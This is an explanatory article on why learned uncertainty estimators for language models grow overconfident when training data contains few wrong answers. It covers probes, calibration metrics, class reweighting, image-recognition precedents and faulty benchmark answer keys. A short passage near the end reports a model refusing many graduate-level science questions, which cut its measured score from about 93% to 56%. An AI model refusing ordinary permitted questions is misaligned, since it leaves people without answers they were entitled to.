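# Why uncertainty estimators for language models become overconfident when hard training data runs out

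## What an uncertainty estimator is and how its confidence is scored

An uncertainty estimator assigns each of a language model's answers a probability of being correct. A program can use that probability to withhold a doubtful answer, ask the user for clarification, or pass the case to a person. Many estimators learn to predict whether an answer is correct by training on the model's answers, each marked right or wrong. This training requires wrong answers, which are becoming scarce for strong models. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) describes the resulting problem. If a model is consistently and correctly confident on all the available data, an estimator trained on that data may overestimate confidence on unfamiliar questions. This matters because the model will almost certainly get some questions wrong in real use.

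The target model is the model whose answers the estimator judges. "Confidence" here means the number the estimator gives to a single answer. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidence from uncertainty in a narrower sense, the spread of the model's own predictions. The two can differ, since a model may give the same wrong answer every time, with no spread at all. Spread is therefore only a clue to whether an answer is correct.

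### With grades and without

Supervised estimators learn from graded examples, each made up of a question, the target model's answer, and a label marking the answer as right or wrong. For short trivia answers, the label can come from a string comparison with a reference answer. For open-ended answers, *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) uses a strong second language model to decide whether the answer and reference match.

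A probe is a small classifier, often one linear layer, that reads the target model's hidden states. A hidden state is the vector of internal numbers that a model computes at a given layer for a given token (a word or piece of a word). Only the probe is trained, and the target model stays frozen. Fine-tuning a judge is more involved because training also changes the network that computes the hidden states. Kapoor and colleagues do this with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small trainable matrices to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged. One version of their judge receives the question, the proposed answer and a multiple-choice query about whether the answer is correct, and its confidence is the probability it assigns to "yes".

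Other estimators don't need grades. The one that takes the least compute uses the probability that the target model assigns to its own answer. A language model writes one token at a time and gives every candidate token a probability, so multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole string. This is a sensible confidence score for a multiple-choice question, where the answer is a single letter. It works less well for free text, because the probability is split among different wordings of the same answer. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han et al., 2024) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Longer wordings also tend to score lower because more probabilities are multiplied together.

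An estimator can also get a confidence score by asking the model. The prompt can request a line such as "Confidence: 90%", from which a program reads the number. Alternatively, the prompt can show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true or false. The program then compares the probabilities the model assigns to those two words. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) calls the probability of "true" P(True).

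A more expensive route is to put the same question to the model several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy is the best-known measure of this kind, and Kossen and colleagues compute it in three steps. They sample ten answers with some randomness switched on. They group the answers by meaning, putting two in the same group when each implies the other. Then, with $p_k$ as the share of answers in group $k$, they compute

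$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k .$$

If every sample names Paris, there is one group with a share of 1 and the entropy is 0. If three samples name Naples, Rome and Berlin, each group has a share of one third and the entropy is log 3, about 1.10. Converting entropy into a probability of being right takes at least a few graded answers. The distinction between graded and ungraded methods is not sharp, since Kossen and colleagues train a probe to predict whether semantic entropy is high or low, using labels that come from the model's own samples and require no grading.

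### How a linear probe turns a question into a probability

Suppose the question is about the capital of France. The target model processes the text layer by layer, and at one chosen layer and token the builder of the probe copies out the hidden state $h$. In the small model that *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examines, each hidden state is a list of 2,048 numbers. A linear probe has one weight for each of these numbers, plus a constant $b$. It forms the weighted sum $z = w \cdot h + b$, and a sigmoid function squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

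$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}} .$$

If a toy hidden state is (2, −1, 0.5), the weights are (0.8, 0.3, −0.6) and the constant is 0.2, the sum is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.2. The sigmoid turns 1.2 into 0.77, so the probe gives the answer a 77% chance of being right.

To find the weights, the training program computes $p$ for each graded example, along with a penalty called the binary cross-entropy, which is $-\log p$ if the answer was right and $-\log(1-p)$ if it was wrong. A confidence of 0.77 gets a penalty of 0.26 if the answer was right and 1.46 if it was wrong. The program then adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the average penalty. Right answers push $p$ up and only wrong answers push it down, which is why Hager and colleagues insist that some of the labels must be negative.

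The builder also has to decide which token's hidden state the probe reads. One option is the last token of the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* gives several reasons for this choice. Each token's hidden state can draw only on that token and earlier ones, so only the last one covers the whole prompt. At the final layer, a single linear step turns that state into the scores that decide the first word of the answer. Reading there is also fast, because the probe can produce its estimate before the model generates any text. But the probe cannot take into account which answer the model then gives, so it comes closer to estimating whether the model can answer the question.

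The probe can instead read the hidden state at the last token of the answer. That state reflects the answer's actual wording, so the probe can in principle react to one bad answer to a question the model can usually handle. The drawback is that the model takes its own output as input, so this state mixes information the model had before answering with information from the answer it has already given.

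Reading the hidden state before the answer goes back to Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, who called their estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the question entered the training data 20 times as known and 10 times as unknown, which amounts to a target of about 0.67. They added a small output at the last token of the question and trained it to predict this share, adjusting the entire network along with it, whereas a modern linear probe is trained on a frozen model. Hager and colleagues use "P(IK)" for a linear layer that reads the hidden state *after* the answer, so comparing P(IK) results requires checking where each estimator reads.

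P(IK) measures success, which is not quite the same as knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit the researcher Owain Evans with a counterexample in which a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three times in four by picking at random.

### Scoring ten answers by hand

A good estimator needs calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right, so about 80% of the answers given 80% confidence should be correct. Discrimination means giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Here are ten invented answers, sorted by confidence, six of them right.

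| Answer | Confidence | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | right | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.90 | right | 0.0100 |
| 3 | 0.85 | wrong | 0.7225 |
| 4 | 0.80 | right | 0.0400 |
| 5 | 0.75 | right | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.70 | right | 0.0900 |
| 7 | 0.65 | wrong | 0.4225 |
| 8 | 0.60 | wrong | 0.3600 |
| 9 | 0.55 | right | 0.2025 |
| 10 | 0.50 | wrong | 0.2500 |

The **Brier score** is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The last column sums to 2.1625, so the Brier score is 0.216. Lower is better. An estimator that always gives a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25, whatever the outcomes.

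**Expected calibration error (ECE)** is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. Again, lower is better. If the table is split in half, the top five answers have a mean confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.80, a gap of 0.05. The bottom five have a mean confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.40, a gap of 0.20. The ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.125. The estimator is overconfident in both halves, since its mean confidence exceeds its accuracy.

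That figure depends on the grouping. With ten groups of one answer each, the same table would give an ECE of 0.395. Kadavath and colleagues use ten groups with equal numbers of predictions. Liang and colleagues define ECE with confidence ranges of equal width and weight each gap by the number of answers in the range. Small differences in ECE between papers, or on a few dozen answers, deserve little trust.

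**AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random right answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 right-wrong pairs. The wrong answer at 0.85 has two right answers above it, those at 0.65 and 0.60 have five each, and the one at 0.50 has all six. So 18 of the 24 pairs are in the correct order, and the AUROC is 0.75. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

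Liang and colleagues note that an estimator can score perfectly on either calibration or discrimination and still do badly on the other. Two other estimators, applied to the same ten answers, show this. One gives every answer a confidence of 0.60, which is the overall accuracy. The other gives each right answer 0.95 and each wrong answer 0.90. For both, the ECE below groups answers with identical confidence.

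| Estimator | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten confidences above | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.216 |
| Always 0.60 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.240 |
| 0.95 if right, 0.90 if wrong | 0.39 | 1 | 0.326 |

The constant estimator is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check. The last estimator is very overconfident about its errors, giving each a confidence of 0.90, but a cut-off at 0.92 would flag all of them. It is also easier to repair, because replacing 0.90 with a much lower number fixes the calibration without changing how the answers are ranked, while no rescaling of a constant can produce a ranking.

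The Brier score responds to both properties, so Hager and colleagues use it as their main measure and report ECE and AUROC beside it. However, it also depends on how difficult the questions are. An estimator that always reports the model's accuracy $a$ as its confidence scores $a(1-a)$. That is 0.24 when the model gets 60% right and 0.0475 when it gets 95% right, even though the estimator can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones in either case. Brier scores from an easy and a hard dataset are therefore not directly comparable.

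### Uncertain models, uncertain questions and saturated data

A model's answer can be uncertain because the model hasn't learned enough (epistemic uncertainty) or because the question doesn't determine the outcome (aleatoric uncertainty). *From Calibration to Collaboration* (Devic, Srinivasan et al., 2025) illustrates the aleatoric kind with two patients who have identical symptoms, one with the flu and the other with allergies. No amount of further training data would let a model tell them apart from the symptoms alone. The distinction depends on what information the model is given. If it also had the results of a laboratory test that separated the two patients, any remaining uncertainty about which one had the flu would be epistemic.

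Graded examples mostly capture epistemic uncertainty, because the usual benchmarks give each question a single correct answer. Of the 22 benchmarks that Devic and colleagues examined, only one deliberately included aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty also tends to shrink as models get larger and better, so the training data contains fewer of the errors most needed to train an estimator.

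A saturated dataset is a set of questions that the target model answers almost entirely correctly, perhaps because they are easy for it or because they appeared in its training data. Hager and colleagues study the case where the builder of the estimator has plenty of easy graded questions and no hard ones, but users will later ask an unknown number of hard ones. This mismatch is a distribution shift, meaning that the questions an estimator learned from differ from those it has to judge.

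The standard scores do little to reveal a poor estimator on saturated data. Suppose a model gets 97% of the available questions right and the estimator outputs 0.97 every time. Its ECE is 0 and its Brier score is 0.029. Only the AUROC, at 0.5, shows that the estimator doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, and if the model made no errors, the AUROC would be undefined. If the same estimator is then used on harder questions, of which the model gets 40% right, the ECE rises to 0.57 and the Brier score to 0.565, more than twice the score of a constant 0.5.

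## What an estimator learns when the model is almost never wrong

### When every answer is right

Training on a saturated dataset tends to produce something close to the constant estimator in the last example, and the loss function shows why. In terms of $z$, the score before the sigmoid, the penalty for a right answer is

$$\log(1 + e^{-z}).$$

The penalty for a correct answer is 0.69 at a score of 0, 0.13 at 2, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. It keeps falling as the score rises but never reaches zero. The penalty for a wrong answer, $\log(1 + e^{z})$, grows with the score, so the two can balance in a mixed dataset. When every label is "correct", only the first penalty applies, and training pushes all the outputs towards 1.

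The slope of the penalty is $-(1-p)$, so each training step adds to every weight an amount proportional to $1-p$ times the matching number in the hidden state, and adds to the constant $b$ an amount proportional to $1-p$. In a toy example, the hidden state has two numbers. The first is always 1. The second rises when the target model is guessing, and on this saturated dataset it is always 0. If the weights and $b$ start at 0 and the step size is 1, the confidence starts at 0.5. The first step adds 0.5 to the first weight and to $b$, which raises the confidence to 0.73. The confidence is about 0.995 after 100 steps and about 0.9995 after 1,000. The second weight stays at 0 because every update to it is a multiple of 0. The estimator therefore gives a hard question with hidden state (1, 3) the same confidence as an easy one with (1, 0), even though the 3 indicates that the target model is guessing.

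In real hidden states, hardly any number is exactly 0 across all the training questions. But a probe that starts with zero weights and is trained only on right answers ends up with weights that are a weighted sum of those answers' hidden states, so it scores a new question by its resemblance to the training questions. A question on an unfamiliar topic might therefore get a lower score whether it is hard or easy. The training data contains no wrong answers from which the probe could learn which direction in hidden-state space should lower confidence.

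Confidence stops rising only when training ends or regularisation holds it back. Hager and colleagues stopped after three passes through 1,000 examples in batches of eight, which is 375 steps. L2, the usual regularisation, adds to the loss a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. If the penalty in the toy example also covers $b$, training settles at a confidence of 0.84 for $\lambda = 0.1$, 0.97 for 0.01 and 0.995 for 0.001. The data are the same in all three cases, so the differences come only from the builder's choice of $\lambda$. Some builders penalise the weights but not $b$, as *Shared Doubt* (2026) does for its cross-lingual confidence probes. With only right answers, training then minimises the loss by shrinking the weights to zero and letting $b$ grow, which gives a confidence near 1 for any input.

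In practice, an estimator trained only on right answers comes close to reporting full confidence every time. When Hager and colleagues trained a probe this way and tested it on hard science questions, its Brier score was 0.743. A constant confidence of 1 would have scored about 0.753.

### Thirty errors in two thousand dimensions

Suppose the builder has 1,000 graded examples and the target model got 30 of them wrong. Training on those errors lowers some of the estimator's scores, but there are far too many ways for the estimator to fit 30 errors.

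If each hidden state has 2,048 numbers, a linear probe has 2,049 parameters, including $b$. Requiring a particular score for each of the 1,000 examples gives 1,000 linear equations in 2,049 unknowns. These equations have a solution for any choice of scores, unless some hidden states are exact linear combinations of others. The probe can therefore separate the 30 errors from the 970 right answers perfectly, but it could also do this if the 30 examples labeled as errors had been chosen at random. So a perfect fit to the training data is not evidence that the probe has found anything the errors have in common.

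The solution is also not unique. The probes that give the same 1,000 scores form a family with 1,049 free dimensions, and they can disagree about answers outside the training data. For example, in two dimensions, suppose the training data consist of a right answer at (1, 0) and a wrong one at (−1, 0). Weights of (5, 0) and (5, 4) both give the right answer a score of 5 and the wrong one a score of −5. But for a new answer at (1, −2), the first probe has a confidence of 0.993 and the second 0.047.

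*The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) proves a related result that applies when hidden states behave like draws from a normal distribution. When the ratio of features to examples exceeds a sharp threshold, logistic regression almost surely has no finite best fit. A linear probe with cross-entropy loss is a logistic regression, so its weights can then keep growing, just as they do when every answer is right.

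*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proved that, as the weights grow during training, their direction converges to the maximum-margin boundary, which lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. This is a sensible way to choose among boundaries that separate the data, but the choice comes from the training algorithm, and other algorithms, such as Adam, can lead to a different boundary. Convergence is also slow. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a boundary that keeps rotating late in training, so a probe that stops after a few hundred steps may be far from the final boundary. Since that boundary depends only on the nearest examples, a single mislabelled error can move it.

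Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, measured how much such solutions can differ. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 10,000 photographs and nine random starting points per setting. On average, 78% of the runs agreed on the label for a test photograph, and 71% agreed for photographs of other things, such as trucks and frogs. If each run had chosen its label by coin toss, 64% would have agreed on average. The networks can also agree on a wrong label, as nearly all of them did when they classified random noise as a cat.

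Language-model probes can show the same gap between training and test. In *Intention Collapse* (2026), a probe on the model Mistral had an AUROC of 1.00 on its training examples from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On held-out problems its AUROC was 0.57, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.79, barely above the 0.53 of a probe trained on shuffled labels. On ARC, a set of science questions, the training AUROC was also 1.00, but the held-out AUROC was 0.86. A probe can therefore work on new questions even when it has more dimensions than training examples. A few errors may be enough to train it if they differ from right answers in a large and consistent way, but the builder can't tell from the training score whether the probe has found such a difference.

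### The success rate, and how to rescale it

What an estimator can learn much more easily from such data is the overall success rate, because every example bears on it. Suppose that it has learned nothing else and, after a 95% success rate in training, always outputs 0.95. On a harder set, where 25% of the answers are right, its Brier score is

$$0.25 \times 0.05^2 + 0.75 \times 0.95^2 \approx 0.68 .$$

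Always outputting 0.25 would score 0.19. The difference, 0.49, is the square of the gap between 0.95 and 0.25.

If the builder knows the new success rate, a simple formula removes this part of the error. Let $\pi$ be the success rate in the training data, $\pi'$ the new one, and $p$ the estimator's original confidence. The corrected confidence $p'$ satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)} .$$

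Here the old odds of success are 19 to 1 and the new ones 1 to 3, so the formula divides all odds by 57. A confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.25, which is the new success rate. For an estimator that does distinguish between answers, 0.99 becomes 0.63 and 0.80 becomes 0.07, and the order of the answers stays the same.

In practice the formula seldom helps, partly because nobody knows the new rate and partly because real users mix easy and hard questions. If all the new questions were hard, a rough guess would be enough. In the example, always outputting 0.5 would lower the score from 0.68 to 0.25, most of the way to 0.19. But on questions the model gets right 95% of the time, a constant 0.5 also scores 0.25, while 0.95 would score 0.05. To apply the right correction to each answer, the builder would need to know which questions were hard, which is most of what the estimator was supposed to find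 out.

The correction may also fail because the same hidden state can be stronger or weaker evidence of an error on hard questions than on easy ones. The formula comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds of success by a likelihood ratio, meaning how common the observed hidden state is among right answers relative to wrong ones. The correction replaces the prior odds but keeps the likelihood ratio from the easy set. Suppose a sign of hesitation appears in 2% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones on easy questions, but in 50% and 60% on hard ones. On the hard set, an answer with this sign has a 22% chance of being right, but the formula gives 1.6%, so the correction turns a badly overconfident estimator into a badly underconfident one for these answers.

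*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found this limit on five public datasets with models built from decision trees. The correction worked after random undersampling, which discards common cases and so changes only how frequent each class is. It failed after SMOTE, which creates rare cases by interpolating between real ones, because SMOTE also changes what the rare class looks like.

### Why reweighting the errors adds so little

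Before training, a builder with 30 errors can also multiply the penalty on each one or repeat it in the data. This is common in current work on language models. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) trains a probe to judge steps of medical reasoning, 26% of which are wrong, and gives the wrong steps a weight of 3 to keep the probe from just predicting the majority class. *Shared Doubt* also weights the two classes according to their frequencies.

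The effect is easy to calculate. Among answers that are right with probability $q$, a weight of $k$ on the errors moves the best output from $q$ to

$$\frac{q}{q + k(1-q)} ,$$

which is the same as dividing the odds by $k$. With 970 right answers, 30 errors and a weight of about 32, an estimator that has learned only the success rate goes from 0.97 to 0.5. With the figures from *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, it would go from 0.74 to 0.49. This is the odds correction again, except that the builder has chosen the factor from the old data rather than the new. On a harder set where about half the answers are right, the result will look well calibrated, but by luck. On the original questions it will be far too low. The 30 errors, however often they are repeated, are still the same 30 points in hidden-state space.

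Medical statisticians have the best measurements of this, because the diseases they predict are often rare. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) used data from 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, a fifth of them malignant. They trained models on the original data and on versions rebalanced to have equal numbers of malignant and benign tumours. The AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.80 with or without rebalancing. But the rebalanced models greatly overestimated the risk of cancer, and correcting them meant lowering the log odds by 1.32 to 1.50. The formula above predicts a correction of 1.44 for the class sizes in their training set.

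*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients and several families of models. The average AUROC fell by 0.002 to 0.01, depending on the rebalancing method, while Brier scores rose by 0.029 to 0.080. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* found better results for SMOTE, which added only 0.009 to the ECE and usually improved discrimination enough to compensate, but its evidence is narrower, covering five datasets and two kinds of tree model. It also found that recalibration on graded data corrected the miscalibration, whereas *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review, cites simulations in which recalibration did not always do so.

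Most of these models had far fewer features than patients. For a probe with thousands of features, reweighting may not even change average confidence permanently. The maximum-margin boundary depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. Byrd and Lipton tried weights from 1:256 to 256:1 and found a strong effect early in training, but for most weights it disappeared once the network had trained long enough to separate the data. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) reached a compatible result for linear models, where weights affect the speed of convergence on separable data and the constant term on other data.

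Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation restored some of the effect of weighting, but *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found no such recovery in a later test on imbalanced photographs. Readers can therefore infer little about an estimator's output from a report that it was trained with class weights, unless the report also covers regularisation and the length of training.

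### The precedent in image recognition

Researchers in image recognition faced the shortage of errors years before language model researchers did. Their classifiers made few mistakes on their training images, which were also the images available for training an estimator. One classifier in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) was right on 95.56% of its training images but only 65.96% of held-out ones.

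One remedy is to replace the right/wrong label with a finer target, the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. If the classifier gives a photograph of a dog a probability of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", the target is 0.3. If it correctly chooses "dog" with a probability of 0.55, the target is 0.55, and for an easy dog it might be 0.99. Because correct answers now have different targets, an estimator can learn something about difficulty even when the classifier makes no errors. But if the classifier is nearly certain of the correct class for every training image, the targets are all close to 1, and the estimator again has little to learn from.

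Corbière and colleagues scored their estimators by the area under the precision-recall curve for errors, which measures how well the lowest confidences pick out the mistakes. A perfect score is 100%. The new target raised the score modestly, from 47.95% with right/wrong labels to 49.94% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and from 48.96% to 50.51% on road scenes. The number of errors mattered much more in a test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Training the estimator on a held-out tenth of the data, where the classifier was still more than 97% accurate, left it too few errors to learn from and cut the score from 57.34% to 33.41%.

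*Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss* (Luo, Wong and colleagues, 2021) reports a starker failure on a larger dataset, ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of two standard classifiers, a vision transformer (ViT) and a ResNet, to predict whether a classifier's answer was right. When trained with cross-entropy, these estimators labelled nearly every wrong answer as trustworthy. Luo and colleagues say this happened because right answers greatly outnumber wrong ones, and because the two are hard to tell apart on complex images.

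They proposed a different loss. It first squeezes the score into the range from −1 to 1, with $s = z/(1+|z|)$, and then applies

$$e^{-\alpha^{+}s} - e^{-\alpha^{+}} \ \text{(right)}, \qquad e^{\alpha^{-}s} - e^{-\alpha^{-}} \ \text{(wrong)} .$$

The signs here follow the paper's description of the two curves, but its printed equation has them reversed. The builder sets the steepness of each curve separately. For the ViT estimators, the steepness was 1 for right answers and 3 for wrong ones, so the loss can reach 20 for accepting a wrong answer but at most 2.4 for rejecting a right one. Unlike cross-entropy, the loss is bounded, so a single badly misjudged example can't dominate it.

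The table gives results for a ViT estimator on 50,000 validation images. The ViT classifier was right on 83.9% of them and the ResNet on 68.7%.

| Classifier | Training loss | Right answers passed | Errors caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Cross-entropy | 99.99% | 0.02% | 0.516 |
| ViT | True-class probability | 99.73% | 0.00% | 0.601 |
| ViT | Steep slope | 87.52% | 38.27% | 0.737 |
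| ResNet | Cross-entropy | 99.90% | 0.20% | 0.512 |
| ResNet | True-class probability | 94.25% | 0.00% | 0.662 |
| ResNet | Steep slope | 68.32% | 67.53% | 0.743 |

For the ViT classifier, an estimator trained with steep slope loss flags about 3,080 of roughly 8,050 errors, but it also flags about 5,240 correct answers. This improves on catching almost none of the errors, though most of the answers it flags are correct.

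The method of Corbière and colleagues caught no errors here, but its AUROC was well above that of cross-entropy for both classifiers. Luo and colleagues counted an error as caught by this method only if the confidence fell below one divided by the number of classes, which is 0.001 on ImageNet, whereas the cut-off for cross-entropy was 0.5. On MNIST, where the classifier was 99.1% accurate, the method again caught no errors, yet its AUROC was 0.988. Its ranking was therefore almost perfect, and a higher cut-off would have caught many of the errors. No cut-off would have made the cross-entropy estimators work well on ImageNet, because their ranking was barely better than chance.

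Luo and colleagues also tried simply weighting the errors more heavily in the cross-entropy loss, with ViT as both classifier and estimator:

| Weight on errors | Right answers passed | Errors caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 0.02% | 0.516 |
| 5 | 97.86% | 2.98% | 0.521 |
| 10 | 46.04% | 55.52% | 0.515 |
| 15 | 5.06% | 94.52% | 0.508 |
| 20 | 0.26% | 99.52% | 0.515 |

As the weight rises, the estimator goes from accepting everything to rejecting everything without getting better at telling right from wrong. A more elaborate scheme, the class-balanced loss, did raise the AUROC to 0.656. Neither it nor the steep slope loss added any data, so the information must already have been in the training images, and training with plain cross-entropy had not extracted it. Part of the reason may be that training lasted only one pass through the images. ImageNet's errors are therefore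 outnumbered and hard to learn from, which is a milder problem than having almost none.

The benefit carried over to unfamiliar images. On a version of ImageNet redrawn in other artistic styles, the classifier's accuracy dropped to 15.94%, and the cross-entropy estimator still detected only 0.02% of the errors. The steep slope estimator detected 81.22%, though it accepted only 44.42% of the correct answers.

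On MNIST, however, the steep slope estimator caught no errors, despite an AUROC of 0.988. The new loss also can't help when the training data contains only right answers. The curve for wrong answers is then never used, and the curve for right answers keeps falling as the score rises, as cross-entropy does.

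## Checking whether the available questions contain enough errors

### Counting errors instead of questions

A developer can tell before training whether a dataset is likely to produce an overconfident estimator by running the target model on the candidate questions, grading its answers and counting the model's errors. The number of questions is a poor guide, because even a large dataset yields few errors if its questions are easy for the model.

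| Accuracy | Errors in 1,000 questions | Questions needed for 500 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 5,000 |
| 97% | 30 | about 16,700 |
| 99% | 10 | 50,000 |
| 99.8% | 2 | 250,000 |

Five hundred errors would make a balanced training set of 1,000 examples, which is still modest for a probe with 2,048 weights. The figures in the table are averages. At 99% accuracy, the number of errors in a sample of 1,000 falls between 4 and 16 about 95% of the time, so an estimate of a dataset's error rate from one sample can be much too high or too low.

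In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested models on 544 prompts that people find easy, some with images. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, so each made only 11 to 22 errors. Across the study, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception. If that share holds for the best models, each made only three to six errors of other kinds.

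Running the model several times produces more errors, but mostly on the same questions. The prompts in *Humanity's First Exam* come in 136 families of four close variants, and the top five models succeeded consistently on an average of 85.8% of families. That leaves an average of about 19 families per model in which repeated attempts reveal errors. A builder should count distinct questions, or distinct families where questions are near-copies, because ten failures on one question give an estimator little information about any other.

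Finding no errors at all doesn't mean that the model never makes them. If its true error rate is $e$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent questions is $(1-e)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $e$ gives

$$e \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n} ,$$

which statisticians call the rule of three. A clean run of 1,000 questions is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 errors in a million answers. Lowering the limit to 0.01% takes 30,000 questions without an error. With two errors in 1,000, the limit is about 0.63%.

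The rule assumes that the test questions are a random sample of the questions the model will face, so a limit on the error rate obtained from easy questions does not apply to hard ones.

### When the answer key is wrong

Some of the errors in a count are not the model's. If an answer key is wrong and the model answers correctly, the grader marks the model wrong. With a model error rate of $e$ and a share $k$ of wrong keys, the false share of the marked errors is about

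$$\frac{k(1-e)}{k(1-e)+e} .$$

The table applies this to 1,000 questions, ten of which have wrong keys.

| True accuracy | Genuine errors | Right answers marked wrong | False share of marked errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 97% | 30 | about 10 | 24% |
| 99% | 10 | about 10 | 50% |
| 99.8% | 2 | about 10 | 83% |

Wrong answer keys on 1% of questions hardly matter for a weak model, but they produce half the marked errors of a model that is 99% right. An estimator trained on these labels learns to lower its confidence on right answers. Wrong keys also distort testing. If an estimator ranks every genuine error below every right answer, but half the marked errors are really right answers, its measured AUROC will be about 0.75 instead of 1.

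Real answer keys can have error rates much higher than 1%. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six physics benchmarks, including the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-written questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. On four of the benchmarks, the physicists checked every question that the model GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt.

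| Benchmark | Questions failed | Faulty question or key | Faulty grading | Genuine model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |

Only 12 of the 250 apparent failures were genuine model errors. On UGPhysics, a set of undergraduate problems and the dataset closest to saturation, the auditors found one genuine error among 22. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, rule-based grading software caused most of the apparent failures. In one case, it gave the model no credit for writing the tension in a rope as $P/(3\sqrt{6})$, which equals the reference answer, $\sqrt{6}P/18$.

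These proportions overstate the problem somewhat, because the audit covered only questions that the model failed every time. A model that can solve a question will still be marked wrong on nearly every attempt if the answer key is wrong, whereas many genuine errors appear on only some attempts. After removing the faulty questions from HLE-Physics, Ansari and colleagues had 116 of the original 202 left, and GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 78.7% on them. That is about 25 genuine errors per pass, compared with about 106 marked errors on the original set. The dataset is still useful to a builder, but it yields about a quarter of the errors that the raw count suggests.

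Selecting questions that models fail increases the share with wrong answer keys. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, contributors submitted over 70,000 questions, and only the 13,000 that stumped several leading models went on to human reviewers. A good model will almost always fail a question whose key is wrong. If 3% of the submissions had wrong keys and all of those passed the filter, they would make up about 16% of the questions that reached the reviewers.

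The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam missed some errors. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how the research organisation FutureHouse audited 321 of the exam's chemistry and biology questions. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about half, while the rest depended on interpretation. Ríos attributes the high error rate to the rule used to select questions.

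*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found the same effect in image recognition. For the five most accurate models, 31% to 37% of errors were on images that the study's judges considered mislabelled.

Checking the marked errors takes little work when there are few of them. A model that is 99% right on 1,000 questions leaves about 20 to read by hand. For larger collections, statistics can narrow the search. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. When the method was applied to 114 models and seven benchmarks, 81% of the questions it flagged turned out to be mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged ones. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, the figure was 95%.

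Refusals can also inflate the error count. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports results for Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The model scored 93.18% when a second model answered the questions it refused, but 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. This raises the number of failures from about 14 to 88, but the additional 74 are refusals, which a program can usually recognise without an uncertainty estimator.

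Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, trained an estimator for models that outsiders can use but not inspect. They kept refusals and empty responses and labelled them as incorrect. This makes sense if the estimator is meant to predict whether the user gets a correct answer, but a builder who wants to detect mistaken answers should count refusals separately.

### Questions the model has already seen

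A question may also be easy because it appeared, with its answer, in the model's training data. The model can then reproduce the answer without being able to solve similar questions. Hager and colleagues point out that developers often don't disclose what their training data contains, so a builder may be unable to rule this out.

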